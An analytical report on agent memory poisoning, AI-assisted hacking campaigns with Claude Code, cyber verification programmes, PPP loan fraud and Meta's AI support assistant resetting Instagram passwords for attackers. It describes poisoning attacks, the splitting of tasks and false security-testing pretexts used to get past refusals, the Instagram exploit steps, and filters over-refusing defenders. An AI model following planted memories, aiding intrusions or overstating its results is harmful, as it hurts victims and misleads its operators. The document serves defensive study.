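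Correct memories may offer some protection against false ones. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a Llama model used the wrong patient's record in 53 percent of attacks when its memory was empty, but never when it already had relevant, correct examples stored. A customer who has paid the same supplier for years may therefore be safer than a new customer. But an attacker can explain why new information contradicts what is stored. In an example from *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent stores the new address and later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker.

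*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after an instruction is planted. The researchers ran agents through 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, planted one instruction in each sequence, and compared five memory systems, none of which was immune. The paper also describes how a planted instruction can spread. An agent that obeys it may save a record of what it did, and if that record contains the instruction, deleting the original entry will not be enough to remove it.

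How freely an agent saves information also seems to affect how easily its memory can be poisoned. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and found Hermes much easier to poison. Hermes has looser rules about what to save and automatically loads its memory into every new session, both of which help with long projects. Two agents are too few to support a general rule, but the result is consistent with how the attacks work.

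### Checking what goes in and what comes out

The most direct remedy is to ask the user before saving. Rehberger recommended this in 2024 for tools that run after untrusted text has entered a chat. Asking is easier to justify here than for a single action, because one bad entry can do harm many times. Yang and colleagues describe a planted "preference" for forwarding invoices to an outside address. If each leaked invoice costs $100, an agent without memory might leak one, while an agent with memory might leak twelve before anyone notices. If one case in a thousand is harmful and the user catches one in five of those, a prompt about a single invoice saves 2 cents on average. A prompt about the memory saves 24 cents, just above the assumed 20-cent cost of an interruption. If the user catches only one in twenty, the prompt about the memory saves 6 cents, which is less than the interruption costs.

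Asking users before saving a fact is harder when the assistant summarizes chats in the background, because it doesn't save each fact at a distinct moment. Users can review the summary later, but OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details and that the sources shown under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Deleting a chat also doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. A user who cleans up after a suspicious document could therefore easily miss a memory that came from it.

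Another approach is to record where each memory came from. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that judging a memory by its content is easy to exploit, because a falsehood that sounds confident earns high trust. It proposes trusting a memory no more than its source, and applying the same limit to any new memory the agent derives from it. The agent then never trusts a claim from a web page more than the page itself, however often it rewrites the claim.

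Records of origin can miss false memories. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature on a memory proves only that an authorised component, such as a plugin, wrote it. If an attacker has hijacked that component, the false memory carries a valid signature. The promotional links Microsoft found pose a similar problem. Their instruction arrives in the user's own message box, so a system that trusts whatever the user typed would probably trust it too.

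Companies can also tell the model not to save anything from outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to refine such a warning. With the refined warning, GPT-5.5 saved 1.2 percent of false preferences and beliefs, down from 99.8 percent, but the rate rose to 15.2 percent when the attack could adapt to the warning. For Kimi K2.6, the warning brought the rate down to 6.2 percent, and the adapted attack raised it to 64.6 percent. Anthropic expects that companies will also need to screen stored text each time an agent starts, to catch instructions that got past the first check. The simplest option is to leave memory out of a risky product, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT agent.

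These checks appear to cause honest users little trouble. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four of them on ordinary, attack-free conversations. Together they increased the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 4.5 percent. None measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, though the study was too small to rule out a loss of a few percentage points. A filter that screened memories as the agent retrieved them made the most mistakes. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9 percent of questions, and a reviewer found good reason for withholding only two of 50 memories. That filter received each memory as a short fragment without the conversation it came from, while a check at the time of saving received the whole message and blocked only 0.4 percent of messages. Bhowmik didn't test how many attacks the checks would stop.

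### Using memory to notice harm

A company that checks each conversation separately can miss a danger that becomes clear only across several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in later chats. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises.

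In OpenAI's tests of risk spread over several conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 52 percent in cases of harm to others and by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. The scenarios were difficult ones that OpenAI designed, so the tests don't show how many real people the notes would help. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

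The privacy objection is that users can't decline. Switching off memory doesn't switch off this use of earlier chats, and OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the same applies to temporary chats, which many people presumably choose to leave no trace. Someone who knows this may avoid mentioning suicidal thoughts, and then the notes couldn't include them. The notes can also be wrong. In OpenAI's evaluation they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate note could make ChatGPT cautious with someone who poses no danger.

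OpenAI may extend the method to biology and hacking, where the concern is direct misuse. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* explains that a customer can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent and send them in separate sessions. Many business customers have contracts under which the AI company keeps none of their data, so it can't compare requests across sessions. By August 2026, Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

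*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a different approach, which OpenAI was still testing with early customers. The system looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal. This protects privacy better, but it may leave investigators with less evidence to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Retained logs let staff read what happened, but a month of business customers' prompts is also a target for theft. Anthropic later said it would relax its rule by letting companies keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

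## Customers who are the attackers, and faster access for verified ones

The argument over how long to keep business customers' prompts is mostly about direct misuse, where the user wants the harm. Neither a confirmation prompt nor a reviewer like auto mode helps much then, so the AI company has to refuse the request, or work out that an attacker is using the account and close it.

### Two campaigns run with a coding agent

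Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data, then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign may have hit 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped with the break-ins, sorted the stolen files and used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. Ransoms ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and were occasionally higher. Anthropic gives no figure for Claude's share of the work or the number of human decisions, though it later wrote that people were still closely directing these operations.

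Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation detected in mid-September, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code to target about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign, such as whether to start breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and which data to take. The attackers had in effect built their own confirmation prompts, limited to the few decisions they thought worth reviewing. In one illustration, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spends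 two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

Several of the agent's conveniences helped the attackers. It could work for hours unsupervised, and connectors let it operate freely available security tools, so the spies had to write little beyond the software that tied those tools together. Their system also tracked its progress over several days, so nobody had to work out where an attack had left off. The extortionist used a CLAUDE.md instruction file to present the work as security testing under official contracts, and so didn't have to repeat the lie in every session.

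Turning off confirmation prompts probably mattered less. An illustrative summary in the August report mentions that the criminal had done so, but leaving them on would only have meant more clicks. Approving 5,000 actions at five seconds each would take about seven hours. A state-backed group can spare that time or write a program to do the approving. Honest programmers would lose the same time per action, so the prompts are not selective friction. Neither report explains how the attackers obtained their accounts, so the two cases provide no evidence about sign-up checks.

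### Doubts about the reports, and the cases of 2026

Several security specialists were unconvinced by the November report. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt, and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that help other companies check for the same intruders. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a worried US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

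Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asks why the models would give attackers what they want 90 percent of the time. He seems to confuse how often Claude complied with its share of the work, which Anthropic put at 80 to 90 percent. Anthropic published no figure for how many requests Claude accepted. But the estimate of Claude's share rests on Anthropic's reading of its own logs. Anthropic also concedes that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

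*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises a broader objection from late 2025, that agents could not yet carry out multi-step work without human input and were not much more effective than older hacking tools. The objection is much weaker now, because Claude models have since broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability, as described earlier, and criminals' agents have also done more.

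Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic published technical traces for several of the groups behind them, and Microsoft separately described one group's methods in July. One team of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. Their agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, and kept searching for software flaws while the operators were away. In a theft by a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

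The most important complication is that some attackers used other customers' accounts. An API key is a code that lets software use an AI model on a particular customer's account, and careless customers sometimes leave keys in public code. A lone activist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner pays for the attacker's usage and is also the first suspect. Because the attacker is impersonating a customer, closing the account punishes an honest customer.

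### Why a single request shows so little

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do. Testers look for computers that can be reached from outside, check them for known flaws, try passwords and record how far they got. Criminals do much the same things in the same order. Testers have the owner's permission, but a request to scan a network looks the same with or without it.

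The spies in the November case took advantage of this. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into small technical jobs that each looked routine. An agent asked to check whether a password works may be unable to tell that another agent has just stolen it.

A company can identify attackers more reliably from an account's history than from a single request. Suppose one in 1,000 accounts doing security work belongs to an attacker, and a check flags 6 percent of an attacker's requests and 2 percent of an honest professional's. If the company acts on single flagged requests, only about one in 330 of those requests will have come from an attacker. If it instead waits until each account has made 500 requests and investigates the accounts with at least 20 flags, it will find about 98 percent of the attackers and wrongly suspect about 0.3 percent of the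 professionals. Roughly one in four of the accounts it investigates will then belong to an attacker.

The arithmetic assumes that flags on honest accounts occur independently, but in practice they cluster, because a malware analyst may set off the check all day. It also assumes that the attacker uses only one account. An attacker who spreads the 500 requests evenly over ten accounts gets an average of three flags on each, compared with one for an honest customer who also sends 50 requests, so the attacker's accounts become hard to tell apart from honest ones. The company then has to work out which accounts belong to the same person.

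Detecting attackers by their activity also takes time. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign from its sustained activity, but only once the campaign was under way. The company then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it found them.

Counting suspicious techniques isn't enough either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The account behind the espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, although several low-risk accounts used more than its 30 recognised attack techniques. The espionage account stood out because its operators had chained the steps together so that Claude could carry them out without help. Although 80 percent of the banned accounts had misused Claude Code, those that used only the chatbot or the API had similar risk scores. The score is Anthropic's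 own, but the results suggest that a company can't find its most dangerous customers by watching the coding agent alone.

Wrongly restricting an account harms an honest user more than wrongly refusing a single request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a customer whose traffic passes certain thresholds may lose access to a model for up to seven days unless an appeal succeeds. If a business hasn't labelled its users individually, one person can cause the whole organisation to lose access. OpenAI's earlier safeguards sent suspicious users' requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* announced a plan to judge most cases by the request instead, partly because not everyone could be expected to join a verification programme. Anthropic has also added blocks on individual requests for clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware. These blocks act immediately but are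 weakest against the ordinary-looking tasks that the spies used.

### What verified professionals get

With verified access, a security professional goes through extra checks once, and the assistant then refuses fewer of their requests.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced such a scheme in February, alongside the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at hacking. In April, OpenAI extended the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). At that time, only about 40 organisations could use Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The two companies' policies have since become more similar. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now accepts individuals on paid plans, and OpenAI reserves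 its most permissive models for approved organisations, under the name Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID for individuals, business registration for organisations, account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of professional testing work, staff background checks, controlled devices | Authorised penetration tests, development of attack tools |
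| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity or organisational review; individuals also need a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval | Fewer refusals on newer general models, and models trained for security work |

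Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have several of the security controls in place. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, so the August criminal would have broken the rules in any of them. OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off until an approved user turns them on, and it requires a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates as critically capable.

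Both companies can revoke access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An individual can lose OpenAI's approval just by removing the hardware key, and OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification.

### Does verification keep attackers out?

The case for these programmes can be set out as five premises:

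1. Attackers and defenders want many of the same things from a model, so a filter that judges only the request blocks both.
2. Blocking defenders leaves real weaknesses unrepaired.
3. A customer's identity and record are better evidence of intent than the wording of a request.
4. Attackers can't cheaply get hold of a verified account.
5. If a verified customer does turn to crime, the company will notice and withdraw access before much harm is done.

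There is good evidence that filters block honest users as well as attackers. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes Claude Code refusing to help look for patterns in the settings of a common programming tool. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of advanced security requests in OpenAI's internal tests, far more than the standard model.

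How much this harms security is less certain. OpenAI says its code-scanning product helped repair more than 3,000 serious flaws, which shows that AI helps defenders, but not how many of those repairs needed relaxed restrictions. The time an individual loses is easier to estimate. A researcher who sends 2,000 requests a year, and loses ten minutes to each of the 5 percent that a filter wrongly blocks, loses about 17 hours, so a two-hour application is well worth making. But an attacker can fill in the form just as quickly, so the application deters attackers more than honest users only if giving or faking an identity is a greater burden for attackers.

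People with honest-looking records may still intend to attack. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had robbed. Bug bounty hunters, who earn such rewards, are among the people Anthropic invites to apply for Defense Access. One of the Chinese-speaking operators had been an intern at a security company. By verifying these people, Anthropic would still have learned who they were, which may deter anyone the police can reach but is unlikely to deter a state's own spies.

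Criminals can also get round the identity check. Anthropic describes an actor who led victims to a copy of a company's verification page, let them complete the genuine check, and kept the verified session. That attack targeted other online services, but Anthropic also reports groups looking for a way in through trusted-access programmes. Attackers could rent an account from someone who had passed the check honestly, and requiring a hardware key wouldn't prevent this if the owner handed over the key as well.

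Shorter-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days and will stop allowing keys on December 15, 2026. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for three weeks, which a seven-day limit would have cut to one week at most. But in one break-in they went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a week is still enough time to do serious damage. A hijacked agent on a verified account is another risk, because it also meets fewer refusals. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI has urged Daybreak users to switch Codex from full access to Auto-review.

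Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models in the period covered by its 2026 report. This may be because strong safeguards and restricted access work, because attackers avoided detection, or because the models hadn't been available for long.

The checks also turn away people who mean no harm. In OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* describes an applicant who passed the identity check but not the verification. Support told the applicant that there were no retries or appeals, though OpenAI's current guidance does allow some people another attempt. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi describes a certified bug bounty hunter whose documents failed repeatedly. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had held approval for more than a month lost it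 through OpenAI's error and was then found ineligible. OpenAI has admitted and apologised for a fault of this kind. We can't estimate the error rate from a few complaints, but they show how an error can affect someone who works alone and has no account manager to call.

Independent researchers can't apply for either company's higher tiers. Organisations in poorer countries may struggle with the paperwork, since in-house teams using one route to Red Team Access are asked for items such as an international security certificate or a paid bounty programme that has run for a year. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists a country's legal environment among the grounds for refusal, along with the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them. Those risks are real, but a hospital in an excluded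 country faces the same criminals as any other hospital. OpenAI wrote in April that it didn't think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but its eligibility rules still determine much of this.

Verified users also give up some privacy. Individuals show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic requires verified users to accept data retention unless their organisation has an exemption, and OpenAI requires separate approval for zero retention. Retained logs are especially attractive to attackers because a security team's prompts can describe unfixed flaws. But without the logs, the company is less likely to notice that someone else is using a verified account.

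Attackers can avoid these checks by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without an account. Verification therefore only denies them capabilities that downloadable models lack. At least some criminals seem to value those capabilities highly. One tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model in more than a dozen ways, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. But Anthropic sees only the attackers who want Claude, so its reports would look much the same if many others had already switched to open-weight models. Once a downloadable model can do a task well, refusing that task to unverified customers mostly inconveniences defenders, and the case for requiring verification becomes much weaker.

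## Fast-track approval of accounts, loans and password resets

Fast-track approval skips the demanding check that the schemes for verified security professionals carry out once so that the assistant can refuse fewer requests later. The company accepts an easily checked signal that usually accompanies an honest applicant, such as a familiar phone, a login from the usual town or a form whose answers fit together, in place of documents, a phone call or a review by someone who knows the customer. Most applicants are honest, so relying on the signal usually leads to the right decision, but how long that lasts depends on whether attackers can supply it too.

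Suppose one in 100 password reset requests comes from an attacker. If 90 percent of honest requests come from the account owner's usual area, and only 5 percent of attackers' requests do, then about one in 1,800 requests from the usual area is an attack. A company can reasonably approve those with little further checking and check the rest more closely. Now suppose attackers learn that location matters and find a way to fake it every time. About one in 90 requests from the usual area is then an attack. That is slightly worse than the one in 100 among all requests, because the requests from elsewhere now all come from honest travellers, who are the only people still checked closely.

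Honest customers would see no difference between the two situations, and the company may not either until complaints arrive.

### Pandemic loans in the United States

The Paycheck Protection Program was a US government scheme to help small businesses keep paying staff during the COVID-19 pandemic. Between April 2020 and May 2021 it distributed over $793 billion in about 11.5 million loans, which private lenders approved and the government could forgive. The program had no robust verification requirements, so lenders could rely largely on what borrowers wrote on the form. This raises the questions of how often borrowers gave false information and whether the rate varied by lender.

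Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, compared traditional lenders with fintechs, financial technology companies that lend mostly online. Because they had no list of proven frauds, they matched the public loan records against other data and looked for four warning signs, each of which can have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | What else could explain it |
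|---|---|---|
| The business is missing from official registers | It may not exist | The register lists it under another name |
| Several loans went to one home address | One person may have invented several businesses | Relatives or neighbours each run a small business |
| Pay per employee is far above the local average for the industry | The borrower may have inflated the payroll to get a larger loan | The staff are unusually well paid |
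| The number of jobs differs widely from the number given to another government program | At least one of the numbers is wrong | The borrower misunderstood a question |

At least one sign of possible fraud appeared on 1.41 million loans, worth $64.2 billion. *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, published by the McCombs School of Business, where Griffin and Kruger teach, reports that 12 percent of all loans and 23 percent of fintech loans had such a sign. The American Bankers Association's *PPP Background* adds that fintechs made 32.5 percent of the loans but 60.9 percent of the suspicious ones. The association represents the fintechs' competitors, but it took these figures from the study. Together, the numbers imply a rate of about 7 percent at other lenders, a little under a third of the fintech rate.

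Griffin (2022) gave Congress a larger ratio in *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*, saying that fintech loans were 6.52 times as likely to be fraudulent. The testimony doesn't explain the calculation, and the figure can't be reproduced from the simple flag rates. Griffin also runs a company that investigates financial fraud, which is a reason to check how well the warning signs measure fraud.

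Dominitz, an affiliate of the consultancy ECONorthwest, argues that the study's signs of fraud are a poor measure of it. They disproportionately flag very small businesses, especially people with no employees who work from home, so they can't be used to compare fintechs with banks fairly. The study also can't establish how many flagged loans were fraudulent, or how many fraudulent loans it failed to flag.

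The last point is correct, and Griffin told Congress that no sign is proof on its own. The first is less convincing as an explanation for the whole gap. Suppose 5 percent of loans were fraudulent at both kinds of lender, and all of those loans showed the signs. To produce the observed rates, about 19 percent of honest fintech loans and about 2 percent of honest loans elsewhere would also have to show them. A difference in customers could explain some of that ninefold gap. But Griffin reports that fintechs had higher rates within every type of borrower, even after the researchers controlled for many features of the loan and the business.

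Seven other measures supported the same conclusion, and some of the patterns are hard to attribute to noisy data. For example, the researchers found 938 loans for "miscellaneous crop farming" in downtown Chicago, each for exactly $20,000, totaling nearly $19 million.

A more serious limitation is that borrowers chose their lenders. Someone with an invented business will look for the lender that asks the fewest questions, so the fintechs' high rate reflects both weak checks and the fraudsters they attracted. If one fintech had tightened its checks, its rate would probably have fallen sharply, but some of its fraudulent applicants would have applied to another lender. The study is therefore better evidence of where suspicious loans ended up than of how many stricter checks at any one lender would have prevented.

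The timing casts doubt on the idea that fraud was simply a result of lending quickly in an emergency. If it were, the rate should have been highest in the first rush of spring 2020. Suspicious lending by fintechs was instead four times as high in 2021 as at the start, and 25 percent of their loans in the program's last month had a warning sign. Their share of loans rose from under 5 percent in the first round to over 80 percent in May 2021. Lenders with high rates of suspicious loans early on tended to end with higher rates and more loans, and fintechs often doubled, tripled or quadrupled their lending in the postcode areas that had looked most suspicious. This is what one would expect if word had spread about which lenders would accept a false form, though the figures don't show how fraudsters chose lenders.

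Two fintechs, Square and Intuit, had among the lowest rates of any lender. Both lent quickly and online, so online lending alone can't explain the high rates elsewhere. Griffin points out that they already had many customers and a reputation to protect. Square handles card payments for shops and Intuit sells accounting software, so each could have had some idea of whether an applicant really traded. That history is a much better signal than a well-completed application because faking it takes months or years of real trading. It also requires no extra work from honest shopkeepers, since they already have the history.

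### Lenders who did not bear the loss

Like bank customers whose liability is capped, the lenders had little to lose by skipping a check. The government took the loss on a bad loan, and the lender kept its processing fee. The suspicious loans averaged about $45,500. If one application in ten were fraudulent, a check that caught half of the frauds would save taxpayers almost $2,300 per application. The lender would save nothing, would have to pay for the check, and would lose the fee on every application it turned down. Even a $20 check is a poor investment on those terms. (Rules on who must reimburse fraud victims can change this calculation, as they have for payments.)

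Griffin testified that each of the four biggest fintech lenders made about a billion dollars from the fees. Kruger concluded for the McCombs School of Business that a middleman should have some exposure to fraud.

*We Are Not the Fraud Police* (2022), a report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, followed an 18-month investigation in which staff reviewed about 83,000 pages of internal emails and other documents from more than a dozen fintechs and interviewed former employees (Michigan Public, 2022). Its main finding, according to Hussein (2022) of the Associated Press, was that the firms had abdicated their responsibility to screen out fraud. ProPublica reported that the subcommittee found the firms lacked fraud controls and chased high fees, to the detriment of some borrowers. Some firms also used their business relationships to arrange suspect loans for their own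 executives, one of whom falsely claimed in loan documents to be a Black veteran.

The internal documents give evidence of lenders' motives, which the statistical study of loans could not, but they don't show how much of the difference in rates came from the fees. Traditional banks had the same incentive to approve loans quickly, since they earned fees under the same program and also passed the losses to the government, yet their rate was far lower. To explain the difference, Griffin suggests that banks had established relationships with their borrowers and extensive programs for complying with anti-money-laundering laws, while many fintechs had neither, and little reputation to lose.

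Fraudulent borrowers had little to fear afterwards. As of July 2022, the government was forgiving over 90 percent of the suspicious loans, about the same as for other loans, and had prosecuted fewer than one in 10,000 of them, or at most about 140 out of 1.41 million. Quick approval can sometimes work if a company or government checks later and takes the money back, but here there was barely any later checking either.

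### Businesses that banks had missed

The case for the fintechs is that they lent to people whom banks did not serve. In *Does FinTech Substitute for Banks?*, Erel and Liebersohn (2020) found that borrowers in the Paycheck Protection Program used fintechs disproportionately in areas with fewer bank branches. They concluded that fintechs mostly added to the supply of loans and took only a little business from banks. Fast approval mattered a great deal to a café owner who had no loan officer to call in April 2020 and could be weeks from closing.

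About 2.9 million fintech loans had no warning sign. If Erel and Liebersohn are right, many of those borrowers would have received no loan from a bank, or received one too late. A fair account of the fintechs' record has to consider those loans as well as the roughly 860,000 suspicious ones.

The first number is inconclusive for two reasons. Erel and Liebersohn finished their paper in December 2020, before the final round, in which fintechs grew fastest and their loans looked worst. The benefit of reaching a neglected business also depends on what the loan achieved, and Griffin cites several studies that found the program saved relatively few jobs at a high cost.

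The reach and the fraud are also hard to separate. A bank that has handled a café's payroll for ten years has good evidence that the café exists. An honest owner without a bank lacks that history, as does someone who made up a café last night, so requiring it excludes both. The fintechs dropped the requirement, and most seem to have replaced it with very little. They could have checked applications against public records, roughly as Griffin and colleagues did afterwards. Looking up a business in a register, or counting the loans already made to an address, would have delayed most honest café owners by no more than moments. The 2.9 million loans are therefore a good argument against requiring an existing bank relationship, but a weak one against these quick checks.

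### Recovering an Instagram account

Account recovery is awkward to speed up because a person locked out of an account has lost the usual proof of owning it. Even so, many Instagram users badly wanted faster recovery from Meta, the company that owns Instagram and Facebook. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) concedes that the company's support "hasn't always met expectations". Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security blog, The CyberSec Guru, which says that recovering a valuable account could take weeks of back-and-forth with an automated ticketing system. During those weeks, someone who sells through Instagram would be unable to use their shop.

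In December 2025, Meta said its systems had become better at recognising a user's own device and familiar locations, and that users could take a selfie video as further proof of identity. It also reported that the relative success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30 percent that year. This is difficult to interpret without a starting figure, since a rise from 20 to 26 percent and one from 60 to 78 percent are both increases of 30 percent. The gain came while Meta was still only testing an AI support assistant on Facebook, so little of it can have come from letting AI handle recoveries on Instagram.

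Meta (2026) announced the assistant's wider release in March. Meta said it would typically answer in under five seconds and could carry out tasks, such as resetting a password, as well as give advice. Meta had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada.

Attackers soon found that the assistant would help them too. A video that hackers shared on Telegram showed someone using a VPN to make their internet connection appear to come from near the account's owner. The person started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link a new email address to the account. The attacker typed the code sent to that address into the chat, and the assistant then let them choose a new password.

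Emailing a code normally verifies that the person asking controls the account owner's mailbox. In this case the steps were the same as for an honest user, but the code went to an address the attacker had just provided, so entering it showed only that the attacker could read their own email.

It is less certain how much the faked location helped. Meta's *Account recovery & support* page says that recognising a familiar device and location makes it easier to confirm a user's identity, and Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) inferred that the assistant had relied on location. Meta has not confirmed this. The VPN may only have avoided triggering the company's other defences. In its March announcement, Meta described a takeover that its AI had stopped by detecting the combination of a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the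 profile. An attacker who seems to be in the owner's home town avoids the first of these signals.

Selfie videos may not have been much of an obstacle either. The Decoder, citing The CyberSec Guru, reports that when attackers faced an automated identity check, they passed it with AI-generated videos made from the victim's public photos. If so, an attacker needs only a few pictures of the owner's face to pass such a check, and most Instagram accounts contain them.

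### How many accounts, and which ones

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by a breach that started on April 17 and that Meta discovered on May 31. That is an average of about 460 accounts a day over 44 days, though the pace may have been very uneven, since instructions spread widely only in the last days of May. Engadget cites a report by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users had discussed the weakness since March, so the first thefts may have been earlier.

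this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) describes the figure as "at least" 20,225. Meta's own filings treat it as a maximum. In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska's attorney general, the company explains that it counted users whose password was reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Two-factor authentication asks for a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Some of the people counted may simply have recovered their own accounts, which is why SecurityWeek notes that the true total could be smaller.

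Press reports differed at first on whether two-factor authentication had helped. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication. Engadget later corrected its story to say that attackers had triggered resets on protected accounts but hadn't been able to take them over. Meta's version is more credible because, according to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video said their method failed against every account with a second factor enabled. Even a code sent by text message, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

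The second factor is a good example of selective friction. The owner already has the phone and spends a few seconds on the code, while a remote attacker has to get hold of the phone or its number. Honest users have more trouble later if they lose the phone. Strangers also reset the passwords of some owners who had a second factor. Meta's count also leaves out these owners, who kept their accounts but may have been alarmed.

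Many thefts were probably for resale. Short usernames claimed in Instagram's early years can sell for thousands of dollars, and the hackers put the combined resale value of the names they took at more than half a million dollars. Vandals defaced the account of the US Space Force's senior enlisted leader and the long-dormant Obama White House account with pro-Iranian images. Meta disputes that the White House account was taken over by the same method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

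Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, cancelled the reset links and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity again. Yet users were still reporting lost accounts on June 2, the day after a spokesman called the problem fixed, and people on Telegram claimed that the method still worked, though sellers have a reason to say that. Meta's own clean-up may also have locked out some owners, who had to pass a new identity check before they could log in.

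### A missing check or too much power

Meta said in its notice that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in a separate piece of code kept the system from comparing the address given in the chat with the address on file. The system therefore sent the reset link when it should have rejected the request.

The attack lends this some support. The hackers asked plainly for the link, without a clever argument or hidden instructions, and an ordinary web form connected to the same faulty code would presumably have sent it too. If the faulty code was the only problem, a better-behaved AI model would have made no difference, and the lesson is the old one that software should be tested before release.

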